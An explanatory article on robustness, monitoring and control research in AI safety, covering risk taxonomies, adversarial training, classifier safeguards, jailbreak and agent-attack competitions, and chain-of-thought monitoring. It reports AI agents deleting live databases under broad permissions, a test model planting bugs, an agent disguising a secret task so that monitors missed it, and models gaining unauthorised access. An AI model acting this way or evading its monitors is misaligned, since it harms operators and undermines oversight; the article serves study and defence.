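# Robustness, Monitoring and Control: Three Fields of Research on Making Advanced AI Safe

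## What robustness, monitoring and control research are, and where the division comes from

Robustness, monitoring and control are three fields of technical research on making artificial intelligence safe. Robustness research tries to build systems that keep behaving as intended under attack, in rare events, and in conditions that differ from their training. Monitoring research develops ways to observe a system, its users and its effects in order to detect danger. Control research aims to keep a system's behaviour within what its overseers intend, either by shaping the system itself or by limiting and correcting what it does. Much of the interest in all three comes from worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control. The same fields also deal with far smaller accidents, which make it easier to see what each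 field does.

In the summer of 2026 an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out actions with little human help) destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test copy. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 and had unrestricted rights. The backups saved only part of the data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported the case, and its title quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

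The mix-up was a robustness failure because the agent did not keep behaving as intended when it mistook the live environment for the test one. A command that is harmless in a test environment can wipe out real data in a live one. Monitoring failed because people learned of the damage only afterwards, from the agent. Logs or alerts may have existed, but nobody stepped in before the data were gone. The unrestricted permissions were a control failure, since an agent with access only to the test copy could have made the same mistake without harming the live data.

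Other cases from the same year are similar. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) described a coding agent from the software tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds. That is too fast for a person reading along to intervene, so monitoring has to be automatic to be useful in such a case. In October, an agent with access to a production server wiped months of editing work on a TV show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) identified the show as a Swedish reality competition. Both monitoring and a limit on the agent's access seem to have been missing in this case.

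In the first case, doing any one of the three jobs well might have saved the data. The agent could have checked where it was, an alarm could have halted it in time, or its permissions could have been narrower. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for having several protective layers, so that one can stop what another lets through.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A lost database is a long way from a catastrophe. To reason about both in the same terms, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed a vocabulary from older industries that handle dangerous things. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a model with harmful aims or a person who wants to misuse one. Exposure is the extent to which people or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard does damage once contact occurs. They combine the three in a schematic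 formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Their example is a chemical plant that might leak. The owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building the plant far from where people live, or reduce vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign merely indicates interaction, so it shouldn't be used to calculate with numbers. "Hazard" covers both how severe a danger is and how common. The formula describes the risk from one hazard, and an overall expected risk comes from weighting each hazard by its probability. The formula is useful for asking whether a given safety measure is supposed to change the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability, a question people tend to skip. In the database case, the hazard was an agent that would act destructively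 on a false belief, the exposure was that the agent could reach real data, and the vulnerability was that nothing protected those data from an account with full rights.

The backups do not fit any of the three factors very well, because they matter only after the damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika's extended formula accounts for them by dividing the product of the three factors by the "ability to cope", or the capacity to recover from an accident. Good backups increase this ability and so reduce the risk. They argue that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, the ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. Dividing by zero exaggerates a little, since the equation was never numerical, but they are right that most engineering relies on being able to clean up and try again, and that some failures do not allow it.

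They also consider how reliable a system needs to be. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its "nines of reliability" are *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so a 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. An ordinary product eventually reaches a point where the remaining failures are tolerable and more nines are a waste of money. Hendrycks and Mazeika see no such point for an existential risk, which they define as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. On the deliberately crude assumption that such catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes a civilisation last ten times longer on average. Catastrophic risk as defined above also includes collapses from which a society later recovers, and the argument is weaker for those.

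### The 2021 roadmap and its fourth area

The division into fields is slightly older than this use of the equation. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is a roadmap for safety research in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its four authors, from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, sorted the open problems into four areas, mostly by what the research does about a hazard.

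In this scheme, robustness means withstanding hazards. These include "Black Swans", which are rare and extreme events outside anyone's experience, and adversaries who craft inputs to make a model fail. Monitoring means identifying hazards. It includes detecting unusual inputs or unusual use, making models' uncertainty estimates accurate, and searching for hidden functions, such as a backdoor that an attacker planted during training or an ability the developers did not know the model had. Alignment means steering the system, that is, building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to write down.

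The argument for working on all of them at once is that solving one problem leaves others. A model with bad objectives can be dangerous by itself. Even if researchers fix the objectives, an event unlike anything in training could lead the model to misapply them, an attacker could fool the model or break into the software it runs on, and people would still need to watch for misuse and unexpected abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate this with a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which a hazard has to pass through a hole in every slice. They describe the picture as highly simplified, and it does leave out whether the holes line up.

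The roadmap has no heading for stopping a system that has begun to go wrong. The idea appears under monitoring, where a detector can trigger a fail-safe and call for human intervention. But limiting an agent's permissions requires no detector, and it would have protected the live database in the 2026 case. Hendrycks and Mazeika include "least privilege", the rule that an agent should have only the permissions its task needs, but they list it among general principles of safe design rather than under a research area.

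The fourth area concerns risks in how people and institutions handle AI systems. The 2021 paper calls it both "External Safety" and "Systemic Safety", and the second name remained in use. One main part is cybersecurity, which uses machine learning to detect intruders, find flaws in code and patch them, partly because an AI system is only as safe as the ordinary software around it. The other is better decision-making, with tools that forecast events or raise considerations that leaders have overlooked. The paper compares AI to nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that misunderstanding and political turbulence made very unsafe during the Cold War. Even a perfectly reliable AI system would be unsafe if a panicking government controlled it.

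Systemic safety, the fourth area, is separate from the other three because it works on the world an AI system enters, while robustness, monitoring and control research work on the system itself or on the arrangements for running it. In the roadmap, AI appears in systemic safety mainly as a tool for making that world safer. Systemic safety is also harder to tie to one kind of risk reduction, since Hendrycks and Mazeika say it can reduce hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The areas do overlap, because protecting a company's models from theft is cybersecurity but also helps keep the company's own limits on those models in force.

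### How "alignment" became "control"

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, turned the roadmap into a university-style course led by Dan Hendrycks. The name of the third area changed, probably from "Alignment" to "Control". The course's *Schedule*, from around the start of 2023, has a block called "Alignment", with lectures on honest models, aversion to power and machine ethics. The course description in the Center's *Introduction to ML Safety* calls the third area "Control" and defines it as reducing inherent hazards of ML systems. The description is undated, so the order of the two names is an inference.

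The contents hardly changed. The description of "Control" lists honesty, value learning, machine ethics and intrasystem goals, the problem of parts of a system putting their own sub-goals ahead of the main one. Most researchers would call all of this alignment, which means shaping a system so that its own aims and conduct are the intended ones. The list omits sandboxes, permission limits and off-switches, which an engineer would probably think of first on hearing the word "control". Other authors use the word for those measures, so a reader who sees "control research" in a funding call or a company's safety plan cannot tell from the label alone which meaning is intended.

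### Other ways to cut the same field

Documents that preceded the roadmap divided the research differently. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out priorities that came out of a 2015 conference and served as the basis for an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark heads. More than 8,000 people signed the letter. In the paper, robustness is the umbrella term for verification, validity, security and control. The question for verification is "Did I build the system right?", for validity "Did I build the right system?", and for control "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Security is about preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties.

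A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between verification and validity. Its makers tell it to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt. The robot meets its specification, so verification would not catch the problem. This is a failure of validity because the specification itself is wrong.

The 2015 priorities have no heading for monitoring. Anomaly detection comes up under security, in a passage on building "containers" for systems whose validity and control problems remain unsolved. There, Russell and colleagues discuss defending against attacks from within a system as well as from outside. The section on control already includes the off-switch problem. A system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it cannot finish the task while it is off. Russell and colleagues call for research on "corrigible"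 systems that do not behave this way.

A year after the conference, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a household cleaning robot to illustrate various kinds of accident. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds that this paper deals more directly with alignment and robustness than the later four-part roadmap, which widens "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects.

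In 2018, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided AI safety research into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories in an introductory brief. Specification research aims to make a system behave as its designers intended. Robustness research aims to keep the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance research aims to ensure that human operators can analyse and understand it.

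The most widely backed recent scheme, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), divides research by the stages of a system's life. It came out of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe harm could be. Development covers specifying, building and verifying the system. Control covers monitoring and intervention once the system is in use, so it includes monitoring, which the roadmap treats as a separate field. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which treats monitoring and intervention as complementary, inspired this structure. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark sat on the planning committee, and the glossary still links verification to the 2015 question about building the system right.

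In 2025 the control area also included research on societal resilience, which aims to help economies and institutions adapt to AI. A second meeting in Singapore in May 2026 made resilience a fourth pillar, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, rather than of single systems, also moved from control to resilience.

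The table shows where three pieces of work fall under each scheme, based on the scheme's own lists if it has them and otherwise on its definitions.

| Scheme | Areas | Giving a system the intended goals | Spotting odd behaviour in a running system | Resisting deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Verification, validity, security, control | Validity | Security | Security |
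| DeepMind, 2018 | Specification, robustness, assurance | Specification | Assurance | Robustness |
| ML safety roadmap, 2021 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Alignment | Monitoring | Robustness |
| Center for AI Safety course | Robustness, monitoring, control, systemic safety | Control | Monitoring | Robustness |
| Singapore, 2025 | Assessment, development, control | Development | Control | Development |
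| Singapore, 2026 | The same, plus societal resilience | Development | Control | Development |

Much of the movement occurs because the schemes sort by different things. The 2015 priorities sort by the way a system can fail, the 2021 roadmap by what researchers do about a hazard, and the Singapore documents by the stage at which they do it. Even within one scheme, the category can depend on what counts as "the system". *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Building the filter is development work if the system includes it, but control if the system is only the language model. (The caption that gives this example mixes up its area numbers, but the reasoning is clear enough.)

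### The complaint that the categories are fuzzy

About a month after the Center for AI Safety released its course, an engineer from the oil and gas industry published a review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer liked the systematic approach but found that the four concepts "seem rather fuzzy". The review asked why a model whose goals carry over robustly from training to the real world is not simply aligned, and how monitoring can be a barrier when finding a hazard does not stop it. Thomas Woodside, who had helped to make the course, answered the point about monitoring by saying that a detector can recognise a situation in which an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. That is a fair reply, although somebody has to build the means of stopping them as a second step.

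Honesty research, which tries to get models to assert only what they believe, going by their internal representations, is the best test case. The course taught it under alignment. The reviewer thought the chapter felt closer to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which the course taught under monitoring. A commenter agreed that truthful AI "could easily go into monitoring". Neither mentioned that Hendrycks and colleagues had already put honest and truthful outputs there in the 2021 roadmap. The roadmap's reason was that people can oversee a model better when its statements reflect what it represents internally. The course moved the topic to alignment, and it came under control when that heading was renamed, so it had three headings in about two years, in documents that shared a lead author.

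Both placements make sense, because an honest model is easier to monitor and dishonesty is also a bad trait that training should remove. They conflict only if each project must belong to exactly one category. *The Missing Layer* (2026) tries to avoid this problem with a grid. It argues that existing taxonomies sort along a single axis, usually either technical method or type of failure, and it crosses five technical layers of an oversight system with six concerns, including alignment, robustness and security. A grid has room for work that serves two purposes. But this one also creates new boundary disputes, because it has thirty cells and separates adversarial defence from robustness, two topics the roadmap had combined.

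The people who proposed these divisions have mostly made modest claims for them. The Alignment Forum post *new deepmind ai safety research blog* quotes DeepMind's Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who hoped only for "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research" and expected their views to evolve. *The Singapore Consensus* explicitly does not claim that its definitions are better than the alternatives. Hendrycks and Mazeika list four areas, then almost immediately offer another division, into AI security, transparency and machine ethics, which they say would cover a large share of the same research.

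A taxonomy of research is useful mainly as a checklist. A company that has trained its agent carefully can use it to notice that nobody is monitoring the agent, or that the agent has permissions it does not need. A new heading can also draw attention to neglected work, as the roadmap did for monitoring and the 2026 Singapore meeting did for resilience. Unclear boundaries between fields matter little for a checklist, because an item listed twice still gets done, but they make it harder to track funding. A grant for honesty research would have counted as monitoring in 2021 and as control under the course's later label, so funding would appear to shift between the two fields even if every researcher kept working on the same project.

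## Robustness: withstanding attacks, rare events and unfamiliar conditions

Robustness is a system's ability to withstand attacks, rare events and conditions unlike those it was trained in. Researchers have a definition of resistance to attack that is precise enough to use in training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues applied this definition to image classifiers, which label pictures, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

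Ordinary training tries to make a classifier's average error small. A number called the loss measures how wrong each answer is, and training adjusts the classifier until the average loss over many examples is low. A classifier trained this way can do very well on normal pictures and still mislabel one that somebody has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry and colleagues therefore set a different target:

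min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Here *x* is an input, such as a picture, and *y* is its correct label. *D* is the distribution of examples, meaning which cases occur and how often. θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, and *L* is the loss. An attacker may add an alteration δ to the input, chosen from a set *S* of allowed alterations, such as those that change no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner "max" is the highest loss that any allowed alteration can cause on a given input. E is the average of these worst losses over all the inputs, and the outer "min" means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

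Suppose that two classifiers label the same 100 pictures, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. Classifier A labels 98 of the unaltered pictures correctly, but an attacker can make it mislabel 60 of those 98 using permitted alterations. Classifier B labels only 90 correctly, and an attacker can make it mislabel 10 of those.

| | Errors on unaltered pictures | Average loss | Errors when an attacker chooses the alteration | Worst-case loss |
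|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2 | 0.02 | 62 | 0.62 |
| Classifier B | 10 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training selects A, even though B scores better on the worst-case objective. Testing A with random alterations would probably not reveal its weakness. If each of its 60 vulnerable pictures has a thousand permitted alterations and only one of them causes an error, a tester who tries one at random on each picture should expect 0.06 extra errors, while an attacker who searches for the harmful alterations would cause 60.

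If the worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no alteration in *S* will fool the classifier, but there is no guarantee for alterations outside *S*. This limit is behind a long-standing complaint that the field spent years on tiny changes to images while real attackers do whatever works. Hendrycks and colleagues made the complaint themselves in the 2021 roadmap, pointing out that malware doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector.

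People usually defend the image work as good practice. In a later post on how each research area bears on existential risk, Hendrycks and a co-author argued that the attacks on vision systems were the strongest available, so studying them gave the most direct view of how to defend against a powerful optimiser. They conceded that little of the knowledge seemed to carry over from images to text. The complaint seems right about *S* but less damaging to the rest of the formula. With a language model, *S* includes anything the attacker can type, and nobody can list or search all of it. Nobody can then give the exact guarantee, so the evidence has to come from people who try to break the system and report how long it took.

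### Rare events and new conditions

The other two kinds of robustness involve no attacker. A rare event is a case with very little weight in *D*. If an event occurs once in 100,000 cases and getting it wrong adds a loss of 1,000, it raises the average loss by 0.01, the same as one extra ordinary mistake with a loss of 1 in every hundred cases. It may add nothing to the average loss used in training, because the training data may not contain any examples of it.

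Hendrycks and colleagues note that a driving system has to recognise stop signs that are tilted or half hidden, and disregard ones that a traffic officer is holding upside down or that are printed on a shirt. This problem remained unsolved despite petabytes of driving data. Their larger example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and then to one another's reactions, wiping a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. They argue that matching human performance would not be enough, since whole societies handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly.

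In unfamiliar conditions, *D* itself has changed. The cases a system meets in use come from a different distribution than the ones it learned from, so a low average loss on the old distribution is weak evidence of a low loss on the new one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as a proposal for research rather than a result, that training against worst-case attackers might also prepare systems for worst-case accidents. Most of the measurements below concern attackers, partly because a tester can repeat an attack as often as needed but can't repeat a once-in-a-century event.

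### Reliable, robust or aligned

Reliability, in the sense of the "nines" in the previous section, is how often a system succeeds in its normal conditions. Classifier A is more reliable than B as long as nobody attacks it.

Alignment is harder to separate from robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. If everyone in its training data was flying home for the holidays, the aims "book the trip the user wants" and "book a trip home" would have produced identical behaviour, so training would not have favoured either one. When a user later asked for a flight to a conference, the assistant might then efficiently buy a ticket home, because its skills still worked in the new conditions but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

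That is a robustness failure, because the assistant behaved as intended in training but not in new conditions. It is also an alignment failure, because the aim it had learned was not the intended one. The roadmap lists such errors under robustness. Hendrycks's later post would exclude them, because it defines robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from sources other than the model itself.

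A model whose goals carry over robustly to new conditions is aligned only if those goals were good to begin with. If a model had the wrong goal throughout training and still pursued it competently under attack and in unfamiliar conditions, no amount of hardening against attackers could fix the problem, and hardening might even make the model more difficult to stop.

### How a robustness failure could lead to a catastrophe

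Weak robustness leads to harm most directly when people deliberately exploit it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and jailbreaks are techniques for getting round those refusals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why they worry more about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field, than about isolated slips. Somebody without training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need correct, detailed help at many steps and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so one lucky answer would not get them far. A universal jailbreak effectively removes the model's safeguards. In the risk equation, the malicious user is the hazard, and the ease of getting past the safeguards is the vulnerability.

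Harm can also arise in a less obvious way, without a malicious person. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so developers may train one AI system to score outcomes by how good people would judge them, and set a second system to find plans that score highly. Like any learned system, the scoring system makes mistakes. Suppose it scores 999 out of 1,000 plans exactly right, with true values no higher than 10, but gives a score of 12 to one disastrous plan whose true value is −50. Its average error is only 0.062 points per plan, but the second system picks the disastrous plan because it has the highest score.

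This is the worst-case objective again, with the plan-finding system in the attacker's place, although the system is not malicious. Hendrycks's post argues that if the scorer were hard enough to game, the easiest way to score highly would be to do what people want. This argument gives robustness research a purpose beyond stopping criminals, and I think it is the best reason to take the subject seriously for advanced AI.

 

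This argument presupposes a good deal of successful alignment, because making a scorer robust does not correct any wrong values it has learned. Much of the research also dealt with small changes to an input, whereas a system searching for plans need not stay close to familiar ones. The post records a further objection, that two intelligent agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude, whatever their goals. That is a strong claim, and it does not apply to a fixed scoring function, which does not reason about other agents. It has more force if the scorer is itself a capable agent.

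Detectors are also learned systems that somebody may want to fool. Banks and other companies use neural networks to spot intruders and malicious software, and AI developers use them to monitor their own models. If an attacker or a monitored model can find inputs that the detector misclassifies, the detector will fail in the cases that matter, even if it is accurate on average.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

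Adversarial training follows directly from the worst-case objective. For each example, the developer searches for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, then trains the classifier to label the altered example correctly, and repeats this many times. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a harder set of small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tried. Against attackers without direct access to the network, accuracy was 95% and 64%.

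The method relies on the search finding something close to the worst alteration. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search 100,000 times on sample pictures. The results clustered tightly, which suggests that no far worse alteration was easy to find, though it does not prove that none exists. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". But Hendrycks wrote in a post years later that no model had human-level robustness, even on the handwritten digits.

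The post also reports that adversarial training sharply reduced the accuracy of vision systems on ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues had found that a robust network needs to be considerably larger than one that only handles normal inputs. So the objection that robustness reduces ability was correct for this method. This is a small consolation for people who worry that safety research speeds up AI progress, since a technique that makes models worse at their main task is unlikely to do that.

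### Classifiers around the model

A developer can largely avoid this drawback by leaving the model unchanged and adding separate classifiers. An input classifier checks the user's request, an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, and either can stop the exchange. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained such classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't permitted. The list permits high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Language models wrote many training examples of both kinds, including simulated attacks, so the approach uses the central idea of adversarial training.

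To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One apparent success exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

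The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of requests from real users and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this version.

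A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a longer test in which people attacked a system of the older design. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older design had 13 such breaks in 695,000 queries, and four of those breaks produced answers to all eight questions. A new classifier that reads each answer together with the request had two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, but with so few breaks, a result at least this favourable to the new classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if both systems were equally weak.

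The final system first runs a check that takes very little computation on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the intermediate version. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The objection about lost ability is much weaker here than it was for adversarial training on images.

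It is less clear how much security those 1,700 hours demonstrate, because a failure to break a system depends on who tried and how long they had. An earlier two-stage version also survived its bounty programme without a universal jailbreak, but according to a footnote, experts working outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

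An attack that gets past a model's safeguards can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks of the kind that had got past the older classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The size of the drop varied between the two attacks, so others may reduce the score less.

### How hard safeguards are to break

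The UK AI Security Institute has measured progress by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. In a system released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer, but it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

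The fortyfold figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it doesn't show the trend for AI in general. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's testing team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Attack times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and adds that attackers have been improving too, so even a constant time would be a sign of better defences.

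AI agents can be attacked in more ways because they act on data from strangers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment (2025)* describes a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 got an agent to break its rules. Attacks that reached the agent through outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in direct conversation.

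The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Many of the violations were leaks or improper purchases, which are far less serious than mass death, and the models are now old. The more lasting finding may be that attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on the others, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. In the Swiss cheese picture, the holes often line up, so a company that uses one model to check another gets less protection than two independent layers would give, particularly if both models come from the same family.

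The competition gives little support to the common hope that models will become resistant to attacks as they become more intelligent, because a clever enough model would detect what an attacker was trying to do. The UK institute compared the models' scores on difficult science questions with their resistance to the attacks and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance. More capable models did slightly better, but Davies attributes the large gains to companies' deliberate investment in defences. Science questions are a crude measure of ability, and models far more capable than those of 2025 could behave differently. Still, the available data suggest that developers can't rely on greater intelligence in place of deliberate defences.

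More recent results support this. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. All four were frontier models, so differences in intelligence can't easily explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. FAR.AI attributes the gap to investment and says that known defences exist for every weakness it found.

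Those prices assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even $14,000 would not deter a well-funded group. The low prices matter more for the overall risk, because a person whom one model refuses can try another. If several models can give dangerous help, society is only about as well protected as the least secure of them allows.

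### Models that anyone can download

The models most vulnerable to attack are often those with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can switch off any classifier around such a model and can use cheap further training to stop it refusing requests. The developer cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded. People who object that users will just remove such safeguards are right.

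In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to leave attackers no dangerous knowledge to recover. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents related to dangerous biology from the training data. More than 90% of the documents passed a keyword check and needed no further review. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others, while the milder version used a trained classifier on part of the data to keep harmless documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

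They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier safeguards, added after a model had learned the material, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant is based on this comparison, and does not mean that a filtered model learns ten times more slowly than an unfiltered one. Even further training on harmless encyclopedia text undid the added safeguards that the team tested for comparison, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing material.

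The models were tested with exam-style questions on related but harmless knowledge, and such questions are easy to answer correctly without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. Doing well on the remaining questions still falls short of being able to make a weapon. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out missing facts from what the filter leaves in.

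A filtered model could still use dangerous information well when the researchers put the relevant passage in its prompt. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this problem, and combining it with filtering worked better than using either alone. None of the defences withstood a combined attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who already has the right document may not gain much from the model. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to combine information from many documents.

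The UK institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. It describes their benefit as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most malicious people cannot yet use it. In late 2025, it estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by four to eight months. Even an unbreakable safeguard on a closed model would delay misuse by about that long, unless the open models that follow have safeguards that survive tampering.

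## Monitoring: detecting danger in time to act

The UK AI Security Institute's experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested, so developers also need monitoring, which is meant to detect when a model is giving dangerous help or doing something nobody asked for.

Evaluation before release looks for the same dangers in situations that the evaluators have chosen, whereas a monitor has to handle whatever happens in real use. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a case where this difference mattered. To test its own procedures, the company trained a model that would plant bugs in code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file. The company's audit missed the problem, but its monitoring system detected the bad behaviour. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of monitoring, because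 the model had not been trained to hide what it was doing.

Interpretability research can give a monitor internal signals to read, but it also has other uses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using it to investigate afterwards why the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Intervention, such as halting an agent that is deleting the wrong files, is a separate step from monitoring.

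### What there is to watch

The most obvious things to monitor are a model's inputs and outputs. The classifiers described in the previous section check both and can catch a plain request for help with a weapon. They are less useful when each question looks harmless but the project as a whole is dangerous, or when an agent does harm through its actions and describes them as routine.

An agent's actions include the commands it runs, the files it changes and the websites it contacts. An agent usually has to take one of these actions to cause harm, so the harm is hard to hide completely, but the purpose of an action can be unclear. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, gave an agent running on OpenAI's o3-pro an official task, to coax a password out of a smaller model, and a secret one, to copy a certain phrase into a file. The agent tried the phrase as a password guess, then recorded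 it in the file as a candidate. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), every monitor gave this run a low suspicion score.

Patterns across users can reveal a project that somebody has split among many sessions or accounts, each harmless by itself. To find these patterns, a company has to keep and link records, and it will still miss a person who needs only one conversation.

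Real-world incidents are the last resort for detecting danger. Anthropic learns of some strange behaviour from users' complaints, emails and social media posts. These reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, but they tend to arrive after the damage is done, as when an agent wiped a TV show's editing work.

### Written reasoning

Most leading models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that this text gives overseers a rare opportunity to detect misbehaviour. The position paper's several dozen authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They pointed out that models caught cheating or following malicious instructions had often written in their reasoning that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

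There are two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful for monitoring. On hard tasks, the model may need to write its reasoning out. Today's language models process each word through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, but this could change.

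Neither reason guarantees a truthful account. Earlier studies had found models leaving out things that influenced their answers, or justifying a decision after the fact. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their team's work helped move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful. A monitor needs only enough of the account to detect that something is wrong. But Korbak and colleagues concede that even on a hard task, the incriminating part might be missing from the text.

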